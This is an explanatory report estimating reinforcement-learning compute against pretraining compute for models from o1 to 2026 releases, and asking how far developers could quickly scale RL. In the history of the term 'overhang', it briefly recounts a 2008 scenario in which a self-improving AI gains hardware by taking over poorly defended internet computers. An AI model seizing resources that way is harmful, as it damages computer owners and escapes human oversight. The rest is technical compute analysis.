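# Moving Pretraining Compute to Reinforcement Learning as a Compute Overhang

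## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the idea of a compute overhang

Developers train large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages run on much the same kind of chip. Until late 2024, pretraining used nearly all of the compute (computing work) that went into training.

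Then OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, meaning a model trained through RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers. RL worked well even on small budgets. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that RL for a comparable Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, cost about $1 million, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a single model. Some observers concluded that developers could raise RL compute by a factor of ten or a hundred almost at once, on clusters they already had. A compute overhang is existing computing capacity that a new method could use immediately. The dispute over this one is about its headroom, the factor by which a developer could raise RL compute using only capacity it already has.

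### What each stage spends compute on

Pretraining starts from a fixed stock of text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. In a typical run, the model goes through most of the text only once. Because each passage exists in advance, the chips can work on all its positions at the same time. Pretraining produces the base model, which has broad knowledge but gains little from being told to think for longer.

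RL uses environments instead of existing text. An environment is a task together with the software that runs it and scores the attempt, such as a mathematics problem and a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one. The model generates several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts. The environment scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. The adjusted model then generates the next batch. Microsoft ran this loop 90 times to train Phi-4-reasoning, a small reasoning model, with 64 problems in each round and eight rollouts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts in all.

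RL compute goes to generating, scoring and updating, whereas pretraining compute goes almost entirely to updating. Generation is also hard to run efficiently on the chips, since the model must finish one token of a rollout before it can start the next. The reward can be sparse too. Epoch AI explained that R1 was rewarded only for the correctness of its final answer, with no credit for good steps along the way. That suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer, much better than it suits a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where one attempt takes minutes.

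In practice, the stages are less distinct. Many developers add supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and RL, training the model to imitate worked examples. Microsoft trained a model on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia used some from R1 to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra, so both models gained some of the benefit of RL that another company had paid for. For this reason, Epoch AI found it unclear what should count as "reasoning compute", and settled on the RL stage as the probable main driver of progress at the frontier. The argument about headroom concerns RL on tasks with a checkable score, rather than the older RL from human feedback, which mostly shapes a model's manner and helpfulness.

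### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. Training runs take so many that people write the totals as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. A GPU-hour is one hour of running a single graphics processor, the standard chip for AI. Multiplying GPU-hours by the hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars.

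Nvidia's figures for Llama-Nemotron Ultra allow a full conversion. The company reported that the RL stage took 140,000 hours on its H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. No large run reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and Epoch AI assumed that 30% of it was useful work. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

140,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

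Nvidia developed the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, so RL used roughly 0.4% as much compute as pretraining. That share could easily be off by a factor of two. The 30% figure comes from large training runs in general, and RL may use the chips more or less efficiently. Nvidia also generated its rollouts at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, a typical cloud price, the RL cost about $280,000.

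When a developer doesn't publish GPU-hours, outsiders estimate training compute using the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the model, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much compute, or another 4 FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. The rule can also be used to estimate the number of training tokens. Dividing Llama 3.1's training compute by 6 times its 405 billion parameters gives about 16 trillion tokens.

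The same rule gives a rough figure for Phi-4-reasoning. The model has 14 billion parameters, and its RL stage used 46,000 rollouts of about 10,000 tokens each, or 460 million tokens. That comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch AI read the 10,000 from the middle of a graph, so the result is approximate. The rule is also cruder for RL than for pretraining, because generating a token takes only the first 2 of the rule's 6 FLOP per parameter, and developers may discard rollouts without training on them. More careful formulas therefore count generation and updating separately.

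A small starting budget matters because performance tends to rise log-linearly with compute, meaning that each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same amount of performance. This can be written as performance = b + k log C, where C is compute and k determines how much performance a given multiplication adds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the capability of AI systems this way, with better algorithms raising b, though they might instead raise k. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds ten points on some test. Going from $1 million to $10 million then costs $9 million, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs $900 million for the same ten points. OpenAI's published curves for o1 and its successor, o3, look roughly log-linear in RL compute, and so does DeepSeek's for R1. When Epoch AI made that comparison, it knew of no rigorous study behind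 the curves, which covered mainly mathematics. Test scores also have a maximum, so a log-linear trend in them can't continue indefinitely.

### Where the idea of an overhang comes from

The term "overhang" is older than language models, and it first referred to computing power for running AI systems, not training them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used "hardware overhang" in his 2008 essay *Hard takeoff*. He imagined a slowly self-improving AI on a thousand processors that suddenly gets far more, by taking over badly defended computers on the internet or by renting a bigger cloud. He also thought that existing hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that a better theory could produce a sudden jump on its own. He expected the benefit of more hardware to depend on the algorithm. With a stupid algorithm, a few orders of magnitude more computing power would bring only a linear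 improvement, and with a middling one, he guessed that 10,000 times the power might make progress ten times as fast.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg used the idea to argue that human-level AI would arrive abruptly if it arrived late. They were responding to the familiar forecast that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI, and Sandberg summarized their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford, with little left over for more copies, and growth after that can go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers are stuck, and by the time someone finds the right program, the world has far more computing power than one copy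 needs. Many copies, or faster and larger ones, can then start immediately.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) presents the same idea to philosophical readers as a "computing overhang" and adds that the copies might soon outnumber people. The definition closest to the case of RL comes from the forecasting project AI Impacts, whose *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes large quantities of hardware that could be "diverted" to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Under this definition, the hardware may already be in use for something else.

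An early objection to the idea of a compute overhang came up in an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one participant asked why a project would not already be using plenty of hardware on the way to human-level AI if hardware was cheap and useful. Another replied that the *ability* to use the hardware might jump suddenly, but conceded that the jump would then need explaining. A further comment added that overhangs are one-off events in any case.

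A change in research results explains the jump for RL. According to Epoch AI, earlier attempts to improve the reasoning of language models, such as tree search, had brought only modest gains before developers found that plain RL on checkable answers worked. Until then, a company had little reason to spend a hundred times more on RL, and its machines were already in use for pretraining. The point about one-off events still applies, though, because a developer cannot move the same capacity to RL twice.

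Much of the later literature instead uses "overhang" for the backlog that might build up during a pause in AI development. If a ban on progress lasted five years while chips kept improving, developers could train far larger systems as soon as it ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for such jumps in the history of technology and found none, with land speed records as a partial exception. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that catches up faster after a pause because its compute grew in the meantime. In that model, the faster catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. Neither result settles much about RL, because nobody paused and the compute was in use throughout.

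Others have used the idea to argue for developing AI quickly, on the grounds that no backlog of unused hardware can form if AI always occupies most of the world's hardware. The page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, rejects this argument. It notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman used the argument in 2023 and then rushed to build much more hardware. The page also points out that once a training run ends, its machines are free for other work, which could include RL.

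People use "compute overhang" in many ways. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* defines the term by new algorithms that exploit existing computing power far more efficiently. A forum post called *Taboo "compute overhang"* advised people to define the term every time or drop it. It gave the best single definition as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. The RL case is related but narrower, because one stage of training could grow quickly whether or not the whole run did.

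### Idle, moved and newly bought machines

A sudden rise in the compute behind a method can come from idle machines, machines moved from other work, or machines the developer has just bought. Idle machines cost little to put to work, but a company short of chips will not have many. Buying machines is slow because someone has to make, house and power the chips. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes around 20 months and a hundredfold increase takes more than three years.

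Moving machines from pretraining to RL can be much faster, but it has a hard limit. A hypothetical developer might have 100 units of training compute a year, with 98 going to pretraining and 2 to RL. Moving 48 units to RL would bring the two stages to parity, where each uses the same amount of compute, and would multiply RL compute by 25. Moving the remaining 50 units would only double RL compute from there, and would leave the developer with no new base model. If RL starts with a share *s* of a fixed total, reallocation can multiply its compute by at most 1/*s*, or by 1/(2*s*) at parity. Any estimate of headroom therefore depends heavily on the starting share.

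Moving compute to RL also reduces pretraining, which using idle machines would not do. At parity, the hypothetical developer has cut its pretraining compute roughly in half, a loss of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, and has gained 1.4 orders of magnitude of RL compute. The trade looks favorable if an order of magnitude is worth about as much in either stage, but it may not be, and RL builds on whatever the base model can already do.

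In practice, a developer can also run RL on a cluster that has just finished pretraining and start the next base model later. This increases the compute used for the current model without adding machines. Capacity can also come from the large numbers of chips that companies use for experiments and for inference, the work of answering users. Epoch AI expected spending on development and on serving users to remain similar in size, so a company could move inference compute to RL if it was willing to serve users less.

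Growth of this kind can be hidden because the developer's total compute need not change. The invented company uses 100 units both before and after the move, so its chip purchases, electricity use and data centres would look normal in the year its RL compute rose 25-fold. Only the split between the training stages would show the change, and most companies do not publish it. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3, for example, is known from a chart that OpenAI showed in a livestream, and Epoch AI had to infer that the chart's horizontal axis meant RL compute.

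## How much compute reinforcement learning has used, from o1 to the models of 2026

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have not published how many FLOP they used for RL on any model. The public record consists of GPU-hours from DeepSeek and Nvidia, a dollar figure from Xiaomi, two OpenAI charts with no numbers on the compute axis, a bar chart from xAI, an upper limit from Anthropic, and many outside estimates. The ratios in the table compare RL with the pretraining of the same model. Some developers report hours and others report dollars, so the ratios are not all based on the same unit.

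| Model | RL compute | Ratio to pretraining | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (late 2024) | Unknown | Unknown | Outsiders use DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 101,000 H800-hours; under 10²³ FLOP | About 3.8% of hours; under 3% of FLOP | Hours disclosed; FLOP calculated from disclosed settings |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 142,000 H800-hours, with R1-Zero included | About 5% of hours | Disclosed; an earlier estimate was 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% |
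| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (April 2025) | About 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | About 0.4% | Estimated from disclosed GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning (April 2025) | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated from the number and length of rollouts |
| o3 (April 2025) | 10 times o1 | Unknown | Read off a chart |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Unknown | About 100% | Read off a chart |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Perhaps 10 times o3 | Unknown | Inferred from the length of its answers |
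| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (October 2026) | $0.9 million | About 10% | Cost disclosed; ratio estimated |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (October 2026) | $2.6 million | About 17% | Cost disclosed; ratio estimated |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ FLOP with pretraining included | Unknown | Upper limit disclosed |

### The unlabelled charts for o1 and o3

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed a chart of the model's score on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, against training compute. The compute axis was logarithmic but had no numbers. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so anyone who can tell how long one order of magnitude is can measure the ratio of compute between two points, but not the amount at either. The points for o1 covered about two orders of magnitude.

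OpenAI's livestream for o3, in April 2025, included a longer chart of the same kind. The points for o1 now covered about three orders of magnitude, and the last point for o3 lay one more order of magnitude to the right, which is where the "10 times" comes from. The presenters didn't explain what kind of compute the axis measured. If it was RL compute alone, the increase could have been a small extra expense, but if it was total training compute, o3 would have required one of the largest training runs in the world.

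Epoch AI concluded that the chart's axis measures RL compute rather than total compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had used one ten-thousandth as much compute as o3, and it already scored about 25% on AIME. If the axis measured total compute, that version would have had a thousandth of the finished o1's training and almost no pretraining, so it would probably do very badly on a contest that the best models struggled with until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to stop pretraining at many different points and run RL on each unfinished model, which nobody has a reason to do. If the axis measures RL compute, the points are copies of one fully pretrained model, saved as RL went on.

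OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* also suggests that the increase was in RL compute. It describes "retracing the scaling path—this time in RL" and an additional order of magnitude of training compute. Press coverage did not make clear that this referred to RL. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4 mini AI models that think with images* reported the presenters as saying that the new models had over 10 times the training compute of previous versions, which a reader could easily take to mean total training compute.

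In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, while the much larger GPT-4.5 reached 0.876. If o3 had received ten times as much pretraining as o1, its loss should have been well below o1's. The near-identical losses suggest that OpenAI built o3 on much the same base as o1, or a slightly better one, and put the extra compute into RL.

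None of this gives an absolute amount of RL compute. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the pretrained model behind o1 "a GPT-4 scale model" in a January 2025 interview quoted in *o4*, but he gave no figure for the RL on top. How much the tenfold increase added to total training compute depends on that figure. If o1's RL had used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, o3's would have used 10%, and total training compute would have risen by only about 9%. If o1's RL had used 20%, o3's would have used twice as much compute as its pretraining, and the total would have risen to two and a half times o1's.

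The factor of ten is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it measures a reasoning model's training compute. If o3's rollouts were longer than o1's, or if OpenAI trained o3 less efficiently, ten times the compute could have produced far fewer than ten times as many attempts.

### DeepSeek-R1: an estimate and a disclosure

DeepSeek's R1 scored about as well as o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek published far more about how R1 worked than OpenAI did about o1. Epoch AI therefore used R1 as a baseline for o1. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million. This compute is about 20% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model.

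DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and updating the model on it takes 6, so 2 trillion tokens require 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The number of tokens is the least certain figure in this estimate.

DeepSeek later published its GPU-hours, which *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the company's disclosures, sets out with their cost at $2 an hour:

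- 101,000 hours on H800 chips, or $202,000, for R1-Zero, a first version trained with RL directly from the base model;
- 5,000 hours, or $10,000, for creating the worked examples used in supervised fine-tuning;
- 41,000 hours, or $82,000, for R1 itself.

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.66 million hours on the same kind of chip. R1-Zero used about 3.8% as many hours, and R1-Zero and R1 together used about 5%. Their combined cost was about $284,000, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $1 million.

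The company's paper on the model, *DeepSeek‑R1*, has settings that explain most of the difference. Training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps. In each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, which makes 512 rollouts. DeepSeek cut off any rollout longer than 32,768 tokens during the first 8,200 steps and then raised the limit to 65,536. Even if every single rollout had run to the limit, the total would have been:

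8,200 × 512 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 512 × 65,536 ≈ 0.21 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's figure of 2 trillion tokens was about ten times the maximum possible for R1-Zero, 0.21 trillion, and the real gap was larger because many rollouts would have stopped before the limit. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 0.21 trillion tokens take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's method also compares each token with a fixed reference copy of the model, which adds 2 FLOP per active parameter and raises the maximum to about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or less than 3% of pretraining compute.

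Epoch AI overestimated R1-Zero's token count by about ten times but its cost by only about five times, because each token cost more than Epoch AI had assumed. Its estimate of $1 million for 2 trillion tokens works out to 50 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek spent $202,000 on at most 0.21 trillion tokens, or at least 96 cents per million.

Because of the same inefficiency, a chip did less arithmetic in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining. Epoch AI calculated in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that an H800 could perform up to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision and that DeepSeek got about 23% of that during pretraining. At the same rate, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would have yielded about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The real amount was at most two-thirds of this, and probably well below half, because many rollouts stopped early. Comparing RL with pretraining in hours therefore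 makes RL look bigger than comparing them in FLOP does.

The figure for R1 also depends on whether it includes R1-Zero. R1 alone used 41,000 hours, about 1.5% of pretraining. But DeepSeek learned how to train R1 by training R1-Zero first, so a company repeating the work from scratch would have had to train both.

The correction greatly changes the headroom for RL. If RL uses 20% as much compute as pretraining, it accounts for a sixth of training compute, and shifting compute from pretraining until the two are equal can only triple RL compute. At 5%, the same shift multiplies it by about ten. Epoch AI forecast that the fast growth in RL compute would reach the limits of total training compute within about a year. The forecast started from the higher figure for R1, though it allowed for a wide range.

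R1 is a less certain guide to how much compute o1's RL used. Epoch AI thought that o1 was probably the larger model, because OpenAI charged much more for using it, and RL on a larger model takes more compute for the same number of tokens. DeepSeek also had less compute than OpenAI and more reason to use it well, but OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023 and may have had the more efficient method. The only figures from an executive at a rival company came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough for huge gains. The $202,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero lies between those figures, though Epoch AI could not tell whether Amodei had particular models in mind.

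### Nvidia's and Microsoft's smaller runs

Llama-Nemotron Ultra, at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and Phi-4-reasoning, at about 4 × 10¹⁹, are at the low end of the recorded estimates. Both stay low under assumptions that would raise them. If all of Nvidia's GPU-hours had run at the faster 8-bit speed, Llama-Nemotron Ultra's total would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, still less than 1% of its pretraining compute. If Phi-4-reasoning's rollouts had averaged 15,000 tokens instead of 10,000, and the total included the compute used to generate them, it would still be under 10²⁰ FLOP.

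Llama-Nemotron Ultra has 253 billion parameters, so at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, its RL compute corresponds to roughly 70 billion tokens. That is about 160 times as many as Microsoft's model processed and about a third of the ceiling for R1-Zero.

The two models differ by a factor of nearly 4,000 in RL compute, yet both did well on reasoning tests. Epoch AI concluded that it is hard to tell from good scores how much RL a model has had. It also doubted that either model was a good guide to o1 or o3, because each had first learned from another company's reasoning model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to develop those abilities through its own training.

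### Grok 4 and GPT-5

The first public sign that RL compute had roughly caught up with pretraining compute came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a bar chart showing that the model used about equal amounts of compute for RL and pretraining. If the chart is accurate, RL compute rose from a few percent of pretraining compute in R1 to about the same amount in Grok 4 within six months, though at different companies.

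The slide is weak evidence for an exact ratio because it was made for a product launch, and xAI gave no units and did not explain what the bars included. The units matter, as the case of R1-Zero shows. If the bars stand for GPU-hours, and RL at xAI got half as many FLOP from each GPU-hour as pretraining did, then Grok 4's RL used only about half as many FLOP as its pretraining. Still, the chart makes it very unlikely that RL was only a minor share of xAI's training compute.

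xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. Chips in that number would get through the 142,000 GPU-hours of R1-Zero and R1 in about 43 minutes, if RL could be spread over so many machines without loss. DeepSeek had far fewer chips, but its RL runs were small compared with what the richest developers could already have paid for.

There is no chart of RL compute for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The claim that it used about 10 times as much as o3 is inferred from OpenAI's charts comparing its models' scores when they write answers of different lengths. On several tests, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 had about 10 times as much RL compute as o1. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level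 science questions. This second threefold saving may also reflect a tenfold increase in RL compute.

The argument has a gap, because a model can reach the same score with fewer tokens for reasons other than more RL compute. OpenAI may have used a better base model, improved its RL algorithm, or rewarded short answers directly. Any of these would mean it used less RL compute than the charts suggest. A factor of ten is plausible for GPT-5 and would probably have brought OpenAI close to parity. But the evidence for it is much thinner than for o3.

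### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, released its MiMo-V2.6 models in October 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report by its LLM-Core team, gives the cost of RL as $2.6 million for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. It also gives each model's active parameters and the number of tokens in its pretraining, so pretraining compute can be worked out with the 6ND rule:

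- Pro: 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Flash: 6 × 15 billion × 48 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Xiaomi did not publish the cost of pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, pretraining would have cost about $15 million for Pro and $9 million for Flash. RL would then have cost about 17% as much as pretraining for Pro and 10% as much for Flash.

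These ratios could easily be off by a factor of two. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar than DeepSeek's H800s did. If Xiaomi got twice as much arithmetic per dollar, pretraining Pro cost only about $7.5 million, and RL cost a third of that. Between pretraining and RL, Xiaomi also trained the models on records of AI agents at work. The calculation leaves out this stage because its size is unknown. Counting it as pretraining would instead lower the ratios.

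Even so, Pro's RL used about nine times as much compute as the RL for R1-Zero and R1 together, and perhaps three times as much relative to pretraining. A single step of MiMo's run, with about 25,000 rollouts, trained on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, roughly six to eight times as many as Phi-4-reasoning's whole RL stage.

The report also breaks down the cost for Pro, with 43.8% going to generating rollouts, 43.5% to updating the model, and 12.7% to grading. For R1-Zero, grading had meant little more than comparing answers with a key. Xiaomi used AI models to judge the quality of solutions, so part of its "RL compute" went to running models other than the one being trained. Under this wider definition, more of a cluster's time can count as RL compute, which makes comparisons with 2025 a little less exact.

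About $1.1 million of the run's cost went to updating the model, which at DeepSeek-V3's price buys about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 42 billion parameters, a rough estimate is that the run used a little over 2 trillion tokens. So in late 2026 a large open-weight model (one that anybody can download) probably used about as many tokens as Epoch AI had attributed to R1 at the start of 2025.

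Flash seems to have had about as many rollouts as Pro, because Pro's RL used 2.9 times as much compute as Flash's and Pro has 2.8 times as many active parameters. Flash's lower ratio of RL to pretraining compute would then come from its longer pretraining rather than from fewer rollouts. Xiaomi pretrained Flash on 48 trillion tokens and Pro on 30 trillion.

Xiaomi made scaling RL the main theme of its release, but more than a year after Grok 4 it was still well short of parity. Its final run may have been as large as it could afford. It may also have had too few good environments for a longer run, or stopped because further steps were no longer worth the money. The published cost is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

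### Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP

Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on December 4, 2026, in response to OpenAI. The post gives the company's own pretraining losses and mainly discusses whether laboratories should use such losses to set limits on AI development. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute and that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心.

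The figure limits RL compute only if it includes RL. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic clarified on X that it does. If so, RL for most of these models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and for any model at parity it used less than 5 × 10²⁵. Given everything Anthropic has published, a Claude model could still have used 20 times as much RL compute as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, or no more than MiMo did.

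The statement puts Amodei's January 2025 prediction in perspective. He described RL spending as tiny but said companies were working quickly to raise it to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million at DeepSeek-V3's price per FLOP, and less on newer chips. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore seem to have cost less than $200 million each for the final runs of pretraining and RL together. The billions may instead have gone to its few largest models, or to experiments and environments.

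In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Willison quoted the exchange in his blog post *Ethan Mollick*. Nearly two years later, most new Claude models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms had contributed more to progress than larger training runs. He wrote that compute was still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and according to 机器之心's account of his post, experiments, synthetic data and RL still need huge amounts of it.

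The word "most" allows for exceptions, which are probably the largest models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes estimates of AI companies' compute, argued that Anthropic's statement was consistent with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, its two largest model lines, and probably for Opus 5.5. The models below 10²⁶ would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

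Nesov had to revise his own estimates, and the revision shows how much they depend on guesses. He had put the pretraining of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of text for each. After Anthropic's statement, he guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The 6ND rule reproduces both totals:

- Before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP
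- After: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the second guess is right, RL could have added at most about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before an Opus 4 model crossed the threshold. These models would then have used less than half as much compute for RL as for pretraining. This conclusion relies on one outsider's guess and a secondhand report, but no other public information gives even a rough limit on the ratio for a recent Claude model.

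Estimates for the largest models have also come down. Before Anthropic's statement, *My picture of the present in AI*, another page on LessWrong, gave an estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP each for Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. The calculation started from a power supply of about 300 megawatts, which would run 200,000 H100s or a larger number of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either could perform about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, and three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is how much compute a cluster of that size could have supplied, so the estimate is too high if the company used a smaller cluster or stopped earlier.

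In his December reply, Nesov used an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview and may share its base model. Part of the drop comes from a change of unit, because he was now counting 16-bit operations, and an H100 performs only half as many of those per second as 8-bit operations. He expected Anthropic's next and larger model to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These estimates all cover either pretraining or training as a whole, and none gives a separate figure for RL.

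### What developers have not disclosed

The most important missing number is the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute for o1, which OpenAI has never revealed and on which the headroom depends. RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3 and possibly tenfold again to GPT-5. If the second increase happened and pretraining compute stayed about the same, a ratio of 1% for o1 would put GPT-5's RL compute near parity with its pretraining compute. At 5%, OpenAI would have passed parity somewhere between o3 and GPT-5. At 0.1%, GPT-5's RL compute could still have grown another tenfold before reaching parity.

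Anthropic also has not published how its totals divide between pretraining and RL. Two Claude models could both have used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one with a small RL stage and the other with compute split equally between the two stages, and Anthropic's statement would fit both.

Even the published figures are calculated differently. DeepSeek and Nvidia reported hours of chip time, including time the chips spent waiting. Xiaomi reported dollars and included the cost of the models that grade the answers. Anthropic's count of the FLOP used in RL may cover only the updates, or it may also cover generating the rollouts. By the usual rule, generation takes a third as many FLOP as updating, but at Xiaomi it cost as much as updating did.

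Training one model on another's output also makes the compute totals harder to interpret. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly on the output of a larger model from the Mythos line. If he is right, a modest total for Opus leaves out some of the compute that made it good, just as the figures for the small RL stages at Nvidia and Microsoft left out the compute that DeepSeek and OpenAI had used.

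Finally, these figures cover only successful runs. Developers also have to test which problems, graders and algorithms work, and Epoch AI thought that such experiments might cost far more than the main RL run. DeepSeek's list of costs doesn't include these experiments, and Xiaomi's $2.6 million covers a single run.

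## The case for a large and fast scale-up

In the first half of 2025, several people in or close to the AI industry argued that RL compute was about to grow far faster than the supply of chips. They made the argument in pieces, but put together it runs like this:

1. Developers were spending very little on RL compared with pretraining.
2. At that level of spending, modest increases brought large gains.
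3. Developers already had the money and the clusters for much larger RL runs, because they were using them for pretraining.
4. RL compute could therefore grow by orders of magnitude within a year or two, while total training compute grew only about fourfold a year.

### Amodei's "crossover point"

Dario Amodei gave the best-known account of the low spending and the large gains in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He was arguing that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China, so he had to explain how a Chinese company had come so close to o1 for so little money.

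He said this was because the industry had only just begun to scale RL, so raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million still brought huge gains. He expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars next, which by Epoch AI's conversion would put RL at about the scale of the largest training runs at the time.

Amodei used "crossover point" to mean two things: that a powerful method was early on its scaling curve and could improve quickly, and that several companies could briefly produce good reasoning models, because anyone with a strong base model could afford to add RL. He expected the second to end as everyone moved up the curve and RL became expensive. This supported his case for export controls, since it implied that chips would soon matter more than they seemed to after R1. But he could see Anthropic's RL budgets directly, so his statement that they were small deserves some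 weight.

The essay gives less support to the idea that existing clusters would be enough. Amodei said that DeepSeek and its American rivals had many more chips than they used to train their headline models. But he also expected American companies to have millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, so the billions he expected to be spent on RL could have gone to new machines.

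He also didn't explain why companies had spent so little on something that worked so well. In May 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas, who was working on scaling RL at Anthropic, about this. Douglas compared the decision to timing a space mission, where a ship that launches later with better technology can overtake one that left earlier. Douglas said companies wanted to be sure they had the right algorithm before paying for a large run, and that by then everyone was scaling up. His answer matters because companies might instead have tried larger runs and found them useless, in which case the unused capacity would have been worth very little.

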